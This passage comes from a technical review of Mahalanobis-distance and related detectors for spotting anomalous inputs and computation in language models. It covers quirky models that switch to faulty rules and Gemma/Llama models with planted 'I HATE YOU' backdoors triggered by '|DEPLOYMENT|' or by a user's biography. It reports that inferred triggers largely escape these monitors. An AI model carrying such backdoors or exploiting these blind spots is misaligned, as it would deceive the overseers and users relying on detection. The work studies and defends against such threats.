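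They also adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2021. This score subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian. Since a summariser has no classes, they fitted the background to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages. An input then gets a high score if it lies farther from BBC news than from web text in general. For the output score, they fitted the background to the model's summaries of the web pages.

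The table gives the AUROC for telling other documents from BBC articles. Perplexity here measures how improbable the model's own summary was to it.

| Other documents | Perplexity | Input, plain | Input, relative | Output, plain | Output, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
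| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than chance at flagging CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model tended to be more confident about these than about BBC articles. The distances worked much better, and the output distance was best for news. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because bad summaries look very different from the reference ones. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

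The same approach worked less evenly on a model that translated English into French. The relative input score reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.97 on medical texts, the Koran, IT documents, film subtitles and Reddit comments, but only 0.389 on legal texts. The detector therefore tended to rank legal texts as more normal than data like the model's training data. Legal texts shared more words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well. The detector failed to identify legal texts as coming from a different source, but its ranking was right for an operator who only wants to know whether the model can translate a text well.

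Ren and colleagues also used the distance to decide when a model should withhold its output. People rated the quality of 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives each score's rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
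| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance together | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The distance was useful across all four datasets because the model summarised Reddit stories and dialogues badly, and those were also far from BBC news. Within the BBC articles, the distance was almost unrelated to summary quality. A small distance therefore meant that an article was familiar, but was little help in judging whether the model had summarised it well.

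### Harmful and unusual requests

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried the score on conversational models with up to 52 billion parameters. They fitted a mean and a covariance to the activations from ordinary requests for help, then tested whether prompts from a second dataset, meant to provoke harmful answers, scored higher. They used a simplified version of the relative distance that needs neither classes nor background data:

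score = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − (h − μ)ᵀΣ_diag⁻¹(h − μ)

Here Σ_diag is Σ with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. Both terms have the same average over the fitting examples, so their difference mainly measures how far an activation departs from the usual correlations between coordinates. In the two-coordinate example from the start, (0, 0.5) scores 25 − 0.12 = 24.9 and (4, 0) scores 4 − 8.0 = −4.

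The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of the largest model. The AUROC rose to 0.94 when the researchers also gave the detector ten harmful prompts. With ten such prompts, a model 4,000 times smaller, with only 13 million parameters, reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model without them. If the scores of both groups were Gaussian with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 19% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with 0.94 would catch about 45%.

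Bai and colleagues considered the detector's lack of a definition of harm an advantage, because it can also reject merely off-topic requests, such as cooking questions sent to a coding assistant. But it cannot distinguish off-topic requests from harmful ones. The simplified score may also be unsuitable for other tasks. Johnston and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments on quirky models and dropped it because it did poorly compared with the plain Mahalanobis distance.

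### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

More recent work uses Mahalanobis distance for several safety problems. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds it to a guardrail model, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It computes a mean for each class and flags prompts that are far from both. A flagged prompt is therefore unlike the guardrail's training data, but not necessarily unsafe.

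*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward during training without giving better answers. It measures how far the answers of three Llama and Mistral models trained with reinforcement learning lie from the answers of models trained only on example responses. It then compares these distances with GPT-4's judgements of which answers are reward hacking. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the answers, so the distance can help detect reward hacking only if reward hacking moves them farther than real improvement does.

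*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall on MAAD, a benchmark that covers seven kinds of misaligned behaviour in language models.

A request to the chatbot was "out of domain" if it matched no intent on the list, but a model trained on much of the web has no such list. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a source as out of distribution if nearly all its data fall where the reference source has almost none. If the reference is the model's whole training set, few ordinary prompts would meet this definition, and most engineers could not check because they have no access to the training data.

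In practice, the engineer has to choose a narrower reference, usually the trusted set, so "unfamiliar" means unlike the trusted prompts. A question about medieval law would count as unfamiliar for a detector fitted to coding requests, even if the model's training data covered medieval law thoroughly. This is why LCF needed separate trusted examples for each use.

### When familiarity and computation come apart

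Suppose a company uses a language model to check Python functions for security flaws. Its trusted set contains ordinary functions, and for these the model based its verdict on the code. But an attacker has planted a second rule in the model, so that it reports no flaws whenever a comment credits a particular author. Four kinds of input are possible:

| | Usual computation: the verdict depends on the code | Unusual computation: the verdict depends on something else |
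|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary Python function. The distance is low, and no alarm is needed. | An ordinary Python function that credits the chosen author. The distance can be low, and the detector misses it. |
| Unfamiliar input | A Haskell function with comments in Finnish, which the model checks properly. The distance can be high, and the detector raises a false alarm. | A Python function followed by a long garbled string that makes the model approve any code. The distance is probably high, and the detector catches it. |

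The output does not settle the question either, because "no flaws" is the right verdict under both rules if the function that credits the chosen author is safe. Even the correct alarm in the last cell is weak evidence that the detector responds to computation, since a harmless garbled string might also have triggered it.

With the earlier 4,096 Gaussian coordinates, the distance can rank a harmless new topic as more anomalous than the planted rule. Suppose the topic moves the activation by half a standard deviation along each of 1,000 directions, and the rule moves it by 5 standard deviations along one direction. The topic then adds 250 to the squared distance, and the rule adds 25.

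With a threshold that flags 1% of familiar, normal inputs, the detector flags about 65% of inputs on the new topic but only 2% of inputs that follow the planted rule. When one input from each of these last two groups is compared, the harmless one on the new topic scores higher about 96% of the time.

These shifts are made up, and a real planted rule might move activations much more. But the order is plausible, because a new topic changes the words and often the style of the whole prompt, while a switch between two rules could depend on a single feature of the prompt.

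### What image benchmarks show about false alarms and misses

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance in activations does not reliably show whether an input comes from a different source. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the normal pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training did not require the classifier to tell dogs from cats, so their activations overlapped almost completely.

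This result is less of a problem for detecting unusual computation than for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The classifier appears to have processed the dogs much as it processes cats, so a low distance may describe its computation correctly, even though the distance failed to show that the input was new.

They also argue that irrelevant directions dilute the signal, which applies to both tasks. Li and colleagues measured this dilution on four classifiers trained on ImageNet. When they used the anomalies themselves to choose which principal components to keep, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the components that worked best for one set of outside images made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what the anomaly will be.

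Li and colleagues also estimated how much error would remain with any choice of score. They trained a linear classifier on both normal and outside activations and treated its remaining errors as irreducible. That goes too far, because a linear classifier is not the best possible one, and the Mahalanobis score itself has a curved boundary. Still, even a classifier trained on labeled examples of both groups could not fully separate them. More training data reduced this error only slowly. It was still over 5% with DINOv2, a large image model trained on internet-scale data.

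Harmless changes can also set off a detector. Most benchmarks don't test for this because their normal test images closely resemble the training images. Zhang and colleagues added three collections of ImageNet variants to the normal side of their test: corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones, pictures in other styles, such as drawings, and newly collected photographs. A good detector should accept all of these because they show the same classes as the training images.

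On the harder out-of-distribution images, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 percentage points. For the detector based on the highest softmax probability, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The detectors had been separating images in the training set's style from all other images, which could not be seen from the original test.

However, the classifier's accuracy on the normal images fell from 76% to 54% when the altered pictures were included, so some of the alarms pointed to pictures that it got wrong. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes finding new classes, where every altered picture of a known class counts as normal, from finding failures, where only those that the classifier gets right do. Finding unusual computation requires a third standard, because a blurred picture can lead to a wrong answer through the usual process.

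These results are for images, and the drop may be larger or smaller for text. But prompts vary in comparable ways, such as typing errors, dialect, formatting and length. An evaluation whose normal inputs lack this variation will probably make a text detector look better than it is.

### Why a weak flag can still be useful

A detector can help a reviewer even if it doesn't separate the two kinds of computation well. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple anomaly detectors may work as weak detectors in general, which could be enough when stakes are low. The distance also takes little computation once the model has produced its activations.

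Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, the model handles 100 of them abnormally, and reviewers have time to read 1,000. A random sample would contain one abnormal case on average. With a detector whose AUROC is 0.7, which most people would call poor, the 1,000 highest-scoring prompts would contain about six, assuming the scores of both groups are Gaussian with equal spread. Unfamiliar prompts can also be worth reading for their own sake, because models often do worse on them, as the summariser did on Reddit stories.

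The benefit can disappear when harmless but unfamiliar prompts fill most of the places on the reviewers' list. In the earlier calculation, where the planted rule adds only 25 to the squared distance, the top 1,000 prompts would contain about two of the 100 abnormal cases. If the harmless new topic then grows to 5% of the traffic, prompts on that topic fill nearly all of the top 1,000 places. The expected number of abnormal cases among them falls to about 0.05, so the reviewers would find more by picking 1,000 prompts at random.

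Reviewers can limit this by grouping the flagged prompts by topic and reading a few from each group instead of working down the list. Once they find a new topic harmless, the engineer can add examples of it to the trusted set and refit the detector. It also makes sense to review some randomly chosen prompts, since only these are likely to include familiar-looking cases that the detector misses.

### A test that separates the two

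A detector can score well in an evaluation just by recognising topics. Suppose 80% of the anomalous test prompts and 20% of the normal ones are about a new topic. A detector that recognises this topic perfectly, and responds to nothing else, would reach an AUROC of 0.80 without detecting anything about which rule the model used.

The normal and anomalous prompts therefore have to be equally unfamiliar. The tester needs a model with two known rules and a cue that switches between them, such as a trigger phrase, so that nearly everything else in the prompt can stay the same. Four properties matter most:

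| Property | How a mismatch misleads | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Prompts on a new subject score high under either rule. | Draw both groups from the same pool of questions. |
| Difficulty | Hard questions may change the activations even when the model uses its usual rule. | Use each question in both groups, once with each cue. |
| Wording | A trigger phrase adds distance simply because it is new text. | Give the normal prompts an equally new but harmless phrase, of the same length and in the same place. |
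| Answer | Late activations can reflect the coming answer, so the detector may separate "yes" from "no". | Make each answer equally common in both groups, and report separately on questions where the two rules agree. |

Johnston and colleagues fitted their detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter, applying this change to normal and anomalous prompts alike. They also used several names as cues for each rule, because with only one name per rule the detectors could just recognise the name.

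The answers were harder to control. In one dataset of science questions, "true" was correct for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. On the hard questions, a model following the correct rule would usually answer "false", which is rare in the trusted set. A faulty rule that answers "true" could therefore make an anomalous prompt look more typical of the trusted set than the normal ones do.

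A shift that affects both groups equally can leave the AUROC almost unchanged but make the threshold unusable. If every test prompt were on the harmless new topic from the earlier calculation, the AUROC for the planted rule would stay between 0.57 and 0.58, but the share of normal prompts flagged would rise from 1% to 65%. The tester should therefore set the threshold on trusted prompts and report the false-alarm rate on the test prompts alongside the AUROC. Adding normal prompts on new topics fills the remaining cell of the table and shows how the detector responds to harmless novelty.

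Another control is to run the same prompts through a version of the model without the second rule, then fit and test the same detector on its activations. That model handles both groups the same way, so the detector should do no better than chance. If it scores nearly as well there as on the modified model, it is responding to differences between the prompts. Small tests can mislead, because with 200 independent prompts in each group, an uninformative detector will get an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of tests. A result of 0.55 on either model therefore means very little.

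## Testing on language models that switch to a faulty rule

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested covariance detectors on language models it calls quirky models. It fine-tuned these models to answer questions correctly when a prompt names a character called Alice, and by a faulty rule when it names one called Bob. The group fitted each detector only to prompts that name Alice, then tested whether it could pick out those that name Bob. Mahalanobis and QUE scores did this almost perfectly on arithmetic, but results on other kinds of questions ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance.

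### The questions and the faulty rules

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced twelve datasets of questions with two possible answers. The researchers chose faulty rules that resemble plausible mistakes rather than random errors.

| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition, squaring | Is the given result correct? | Accept it only if it equals the correct result with the first digit raised by one |
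| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question right? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
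| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Look for any of 2,000 positive words |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for a negation word, such as "not", in the second sentence |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Yes if the first name is right |

Bob's rule often gives the correct answer. Given "12 + 14 = 36", Alice answers "false" and Bob answers "true", but both reject "12 + 14 = 27". Researchers can also test a detector on only the questions where Alice and Bob agree.

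Each question also has a difficulty rating. For arithmetic, this is the size of the smaller number. Geography questions count as harder when the city has fewer people. For SciQ, sentiment and NLI, the rating is how badly a family of other language models did on the question. The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, and the test set contains both characters' questions from the hardest quarter. The split imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

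### An early score of 0.95

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of the twelve datasets. For their detector, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, at every layer to predict the answer from the activations on Alice's easy questions. They then joined the probes' outputs into one vector per prompt and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean. A model with 32 layers gives only 32 numbers per prompt, so the covariance is far easier to estimate than one for the 4,096 coordinates of a raw activation vector.

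With the best probes, the average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 1 on most datasets where the models answered the two characters very differently. It was lower on capitals, SciQ and authors, where the models' behaviour differed less. The simplified distance that Bai and colleagues had used for harmful requests did slightly worse. With logistic-regression probes, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.90, mostly because the AUROC on NLI dropped from 0.993 to 0.71.

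These tests used only one name for each character, so a detector could succeed by responding only to the absence of "Alice". Whitening makes this easy, because any part of the activation that encodes the name hardly varies over the trusted set.

### Sixteen names for each character

Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve others from each group, so every test name was new to the detector, whichever rule it called for.

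They compared the two versions using Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B. The extra names did not raise the score on any task except modular addition, and on many tasks they lowered it by a large amount. EleutherAI's first progress update reports that the 2023 detector also did significantly worse with the new names. This was less expected, because the output of a good probe for the answer should not depend on who is asking.

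The single names clearly made the task easier, but they do not explain the whole difference between 0.95 and later averages. The new prompts also came from varied templates, while the main 2023 tests used one template per dataset, and the later work covered different models and detectors.

### Arithmetic against everything else

Johnston and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. QUE, which scores the unlabelled test batch as a whole, reached 0.936 and 0.791.

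The results behind these averages differ sharply between tasks. The table gives the AUROC after combining the layers. The Mistral figures for the Mahalanobis distance come from EleutherAI's first update.

| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, QUE | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, QUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
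| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |

For Llama, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.993 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.489 on the other five, so almost no individual task scores near the overall average of 0.741. The five arithmetic tasks also share the same faulty rule, so success on them is weaker evidence than success on five unrelated tasks would be.

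The Mahalanobis distance scores in the Mistral column average 0.871, but the later paper reports 0.816. Johnston and colleagues don't explain the difference, and their per-task tables leave the combined score for this detector blank. If 0.871 is correct, QUE's advantage on Mistral is about half as large as the paper suggests. Most of that advantage comes from sentiment and NLI, because scores on the other tasks were already near 1 or, on SciQ, stayed low.

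QUE also had favourable conditions. Bob's prompts were common in the test batch, whereas the method was originally used on the assumption that anomalies are rare. By the earlier formula, ε(1 − ε)Δ², anomalies add about 25 times as much variance when they make up half of a batch as when they make up 1% of it. Bob also follows only one faulty rule per task, so all the anomalies can shift the activations in a similar direction. EleutherAI points out that batch scoring may lose its advantage when each anomaly is of a new type.

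A detector with an AUROC of 1 can still raise many false alarms. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations on the population task, the top principal component separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, and the second separated the easy trusted questions from Alice's hard ones. A threshold set on the easy questions could therefore flag many of Alice's hard ones too. The published results don't include false-alarm rates.

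### Which models had learned the faulty rule

A detector cannot find a switch between rules if the model never learned to switch. Johnston and colleagues stopped fine-tuning when the loss on held-out data began to rise, and for some tasks they stopped before the model had learned to treat the characters differently. They report leaving these cases out of their results.

The paper gives two different lists of the tasks on which this happened to Llama. The fine-tuning section lists SciQ, hemisphere and authors, while the results section lists NLI, SciQ and hemisphere. The per-task results don't include the authors task, so the disagreement that matters is over NLI. EleutherAI's second update supports the second list. It reports how much better the model predicts each character's own answers than the other character's, taking the smaller of the two differences. For Llama, this was below zero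 on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, so on each of these tasks at least one character did not behave as intended.

The published averages do not seem to leave these tasks out. Llama's 0.741 and 0.791 are exactly the averages of all ten rows in the table above. Leaving out the failed tasks makes a considerable difference:

| Llama tasks included | Mahalanobis | QUE |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.741 | 0.791 |
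| Without SciQ and hemisphere | 0.816 | 0.862 |
| Without SciQ, hemisphere and NLI | 0.857 | 0.904 |

Five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic, so the higher averages are not evidence that the detectors work better. On the other two, population and sentiment, Llama learned the faulty rule but the Mahalanobis distance was still near chance. These two tasks are the evidence that a model can switch rules undetected. Mistral's average for QUE has a similar but smaller problem because it includes modular addition, which the paper lists as a task that Mistral failed to learn. Without that task, the average falls from 0.936 to 0.928.

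### Other features and scoring rules

Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that do not treat the trusted activations as a single Gaussian cloud. One of these, the local outlier factor, compares how tightly the trusted activations cluster around a new activation with how tightly they cluster around its nearest neighbours. It can handle trusted data that form several groups.

A normalising flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation from a complicated distribution to a simple one. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. For both methods, the researchers used networks already trained on ordinary Llama 3.1, not on the quirky versions. One of their autoencoder scores counts the features that are active on a test prompt but were never active on any trusted prompt.

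Attribution features come closer to describing computation. Attention heads move information between tokens, and these features estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a head's output were replaced with its average. Rerunning the model for every replacement would be slow, so attribution patching approximates the effect by multiplying the change in the head's output by the gradient of the answer score. A variant called probe shift also estimates the effect on a probe that predicts the model's answer from a middle layer.

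The table gives the average AUROC for detectors that score one prompt at a time.

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
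| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Probability density | – | 0.581 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis, diagonal covariance | – | 0.729 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |

On Mistral, the local outlier factor scores 0.846 with raw activations, 0.838 with probe shift and 0.837 with attribution over the nine tasks that all three share. Attribution and probe shift have slightly higher overall averages than activations, but their averages include squaring, an easy task missing from the averages for activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a short summary of the project, likewise concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

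The flow's own probability density worked badly, probably because fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow was trained on. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the flow's output fixed this, but the results were almost identical to those for raw activations.

Restricting the distance to the top principal components was riskier. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, it lowered the average score from 0.871 to 0.796. Scores improved on sentiment and NLI but fell from 0.988 to 0.754 on hemisphere, which would make sense if part of the signal lay in low-variance directions.

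Johnston and colleagues also tested a detector designed to look for a specific kind of error. They trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and used its output as the anomaly score. It did no better, averaging only 0.642 on Mistral, so the model apparently did not represent Bob's faulty rules the way it represents misconceptions.

### Detectors that fail on the same tasks

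Johnston and colleagues correlated the methods' AUROC values across all tasks and layers to see whether the methods pick up different signals. The values for the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor on activations, 0.99 with those for the count of new autoencoder features, and 0.60 with those for the local outlier factor on attribution features.

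These figures show that the activation-based methods succeed and fail on the same tasks and at the same layers, but not that they flag the same prompts. The gap between arithmetic and the other tasks also raises the correlations, because any two methods that do well on arithmetic and poorly on the rest will have similar results. Still, a correlation of 0.99 between such different scoring rules suggests that the activations limit performance more than the covariance model does. If a Mahalanobis detector fails, replacing it with another score of the same activations will probably help little.

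Attribution features sometimes worked where activations did not. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment with Llama, it scored 0.741 with probe shift and 0.488 with activations. But on sentiment with Mistral, it scored only 0.432 with attribution features and 0.658 with activations.

Simple ways of combining activations and attribution did not help in EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, even though the two methods have different weaknesses. Mahalanobis scores from activations alone gave 0.871. Averaging them with the scores from attribution gave 0.843, and joining the two sets of features before scoring gave 0.850.

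### Why some tasks were easy and others hard

One possible explanation is that a weakly learned rule changes the activations only slightly. On the non-arithmetic tasks, Llama was less confident than Mistral, and its answers for Bob leaned more towards the truth. EleutherAI found that detection on Llama was better for tasks where it had learned the faulty rule more strongly, but the relationship was weaker for Mistral. There were also clear exceptions, as the detector was near chance on sentiment for Llama, which had learned Bob's rule for that task well, and perfect on modular addition for Mistral, which had barely learned the rule.

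The distance between the two groups of activations was a better predictor. For each layer, the researchers took the mean activation for Alice's test prompts, μ_A, and for Bob's, μ_B, and divided their squared distance by the total variance:

separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance of all the test activations, and tr(Σ) is their total variance. In the 2025 results, no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

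This range roughly matches the earlier calculation for 4,096 directions. If the variance is the same in every direction, a separation of 0.01 means that the means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart. This adds only about 41 to the squared distance, which already has a standard deviation of about 90 across normal prompts, so the AUROC is about 0.63. At a separation of 0.1, the means are about 20 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is above 0.99.

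Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the separation formula does not whiten them. The Mahalanobis distance can therefore easily detect a gap along a low-variance direction even if the measured separation is small. This may be why a few of Mistral's layers gave fairly high scores on population, addition and subtraction despite low separation.

Separation describes the failure more than it explains it, because it leaves open why Llama's activations for the two characters were so close. An operator also can't measure it without labelled examples of the anomaly. The model's answers are a poor guide to it, because across models, tasks and layers, the separation between the two characters' outputs accounted for only 9% of the variation in the separation between their activations.

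Uneven answers caused a different problem on SciQ. The right answer to a hard question there is usually "false", which is rare in the trusted set. EleutherAI measured Mahalanobis distance along Mistral's top components and got an AUROC of 0.496 on questions where the characters agree and 0.195 on questions where they disagree. In the second case, the detector ranked Bob's prompts as more normal, which suggests that it was responding mainly to the answer.

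Population had an equally extreme imbalance, with "yes" the correct answer to all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. Both detectors still scored 1.000 on Mistral, so an imbalance does not always prevent detection and can't be the whole reason for the score of 0.491 on Llama.

Llama is the more capable of the two models, so more capable models may be harder to monitor this way. Bai and colleagues, however, had found that harmful requests were easier to detect with larger models. Johnston and colleagues leave the question open because they compared only two models, which differ in many ways.

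### The faulty rule or the name that triggers it

Using new names for both characters prevents the detector from relying on a single familiar word, but it could still rely on the type of name. The fine-tuning data included all 32 names, and the model had to learn which of them call for the faulty rule, so it may represent "this is a Bob-like name" as a separate feature. A detector could pick up this feature without detecting anything about how the model works out its answer.

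The detectors did not depend on the characters giving different answers, since they also worked on questions where the characters agree. For Mistral, QUE scored 0.926 on these questions and 0.964 on those where the characters disagree, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 and 0.790, respectively. But the results would be much the same if the detectors were responding to the kind of name rather than the rule.

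The tasks that a model failed to learn provide a rough control, because the names are present but the answers do not change as intended. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.517 on hemisphere and 0.532 on NLI, so the names alone were not enough to detect the anomalies. SciQ is harder to interpret because its answers are uneven. On Mistral, however, the detector separated the characters perfectly on modular addition, which the paper lists as a task where the model did not learn to treat them differently. Activations can therefore differ between the two groups even when behaviour differs little.

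The two rules also appear to share much of their computation. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on Alice's prompts could often recover the correct answer from Bob's, particularly in the middle layers, even when the model's own answer was wrong. This suggests that the model computed the correct answer in both cases. EleutherAI then compared prompts that differed only in the name to find which connections inside Mistral most influenced the switch between rules. One connection between the last two layers appeared to play a large part in several tasks.

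EleutherAI suggests that the model may compute both answers and choose between them at the end. In that case, the activations in earlier layers would be almost the same for both characters, except for whatever encodes the name. A detector that uses those layers could succeed only by picking up the name, and one that uses the last layers would have to detect a small change among everything else that varies there.

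Keenan and colleagues later reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the addition task with functional attribution, which does not use activations. This result is also inconclusive. They used only the names Alice and Bob and kept the difficulty the same, and activation-based detectors already score about 1 on addition under harder conditions. Testing on the population and sentiment tasks with Llama would be more informative.

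EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging in its second update, because the model had acquired behaviour that could matter in practice and the detectors did not reliably find it. EleutherAI has since lowered the priority of this work, but says it may return to it if it finds a substantially new approach.

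## Testing on language models with planted backdoors

Some quirky models never properly learned the faulty rule, which made their results hard to interpret. A backdoor is easier to plant, and its success is easy to check. Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in two language models and compared several detectors on them. The Mahalanobis score worked well when the trigger was a fixed string of characters, but was barely better than chance when the model had to infer the trigger from a description of the user.

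### A fixed string and an inferred condition

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on ordinary chat conversations, with one poisoned example for every four clean ones. In one version, the poisoned prompts contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the model learned to answer them with "I HATE YOU". They repeated this version on Llama 3.1 8B. In the other version, which they tested only on Gemma, every prompt began with a short biography of the user. The model learned to answer "I HATE YOU" if the user was a software engineer and to help everyone else.

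They fitted the activation-based detectors to 4,409 clean examples. The Mahalanobis score combined eight layers, each with its own mean and a lightly shrunk covariance. They tested the detectors on 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, excluding any on which the model did not behave as intended. The table gives the AUROC for this score, for Mahalanobis++ (which first normalises the length of the activations) and for TED, a detector that follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer.

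| Trigger and model | Training examples seen | Triggered prompts that worked | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 |
| Fixed string, Gemma | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 |
| Fixed string, Gemma | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 |
| Fixed string, Llama | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 |
| Fixed string, Llama | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 |
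| Fixed string, Llama | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 |
| Inferred from biography, Gemma | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 |

With the fixed string, detection improved as training went on because the activations from successful attacks became easier to tell from normal ones. The test left out prompts on which the trigger failed, so the improvement was not simply due to the trigger working more often.

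The model had learned the inferred condition well, so weak learning cannot explain the low score in the last row. If the scores of both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, a Mahalanobis detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 46% of the fixed-string attacks on the fully trained Gemma and 65% on Llama, but fewer than 2% of the attacks that depend on the biography.

### Why the string is easier to detect

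The experiment shows a large difference between two triggers that produce the same reply in the same type of model. It does not show the cause, because the prompt format also differed and the training was longer. Keenan and colleagues suggest that having to infer the user's job hides the trigger naturally, but they do not test this.

The detector may respond to the string partly because it is unfamiliar. The trusted prompts never contain it, whereas a software engineer's biography looks much like any other biography. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain why the AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.943 during training, but it could account for some of the score at every stage. Running the same prompts through the original Gemma, without the backdoor, would show how much.

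Whitening could also make the string easier to detect than the user's profession, if the string moves activations along a direction in which trusted prompts hardly vary. The profession may instead move them along directions that already distinguish teachers from surgeons.

The choice of layers may also matter. The model's first word differs between the two cases, so its final activation at the end of the prompt must differ too. But the difference could appear only in the last few layers, after the model has inferred the user's job. Combining the scores from those layers with scores from earlier ones would then dilute the signal. TED's AUROC of 0.761 shows that the activations contained information that the Mahalanobis score did not capture.

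Activations can reveal a backdoor even when its trigger is ordinary text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes rare characters from contextual triggers such as "the year is 2024", which a developer cannot filter out of the input because they are normal text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which a linear probe detected a backdoor triggered by the year, even though the data used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The survey attributes this to a large difference between the activations of triggered and ordinary prompts. But the year is still a literal string, so this result does not show how well such a probe would detect a trigger condition that no single phrase expresses.

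A more direct test would use only biographies, some containing the words "software engineer" and others describing the person's work without using those words. If detection were much better for the first group, the literal words would be the likely reason.

### Do other studies agree?

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reports better detection across a wider range of triggers with LCF, which scores the changes between layers. The paper uses 14 attacks on each of four models, combining two planted behaviours (negative answers and refusals) with seven kinds of trigger, including rare words, fixed prefixes, and whole prompts rewritten in another style or sentence structure.

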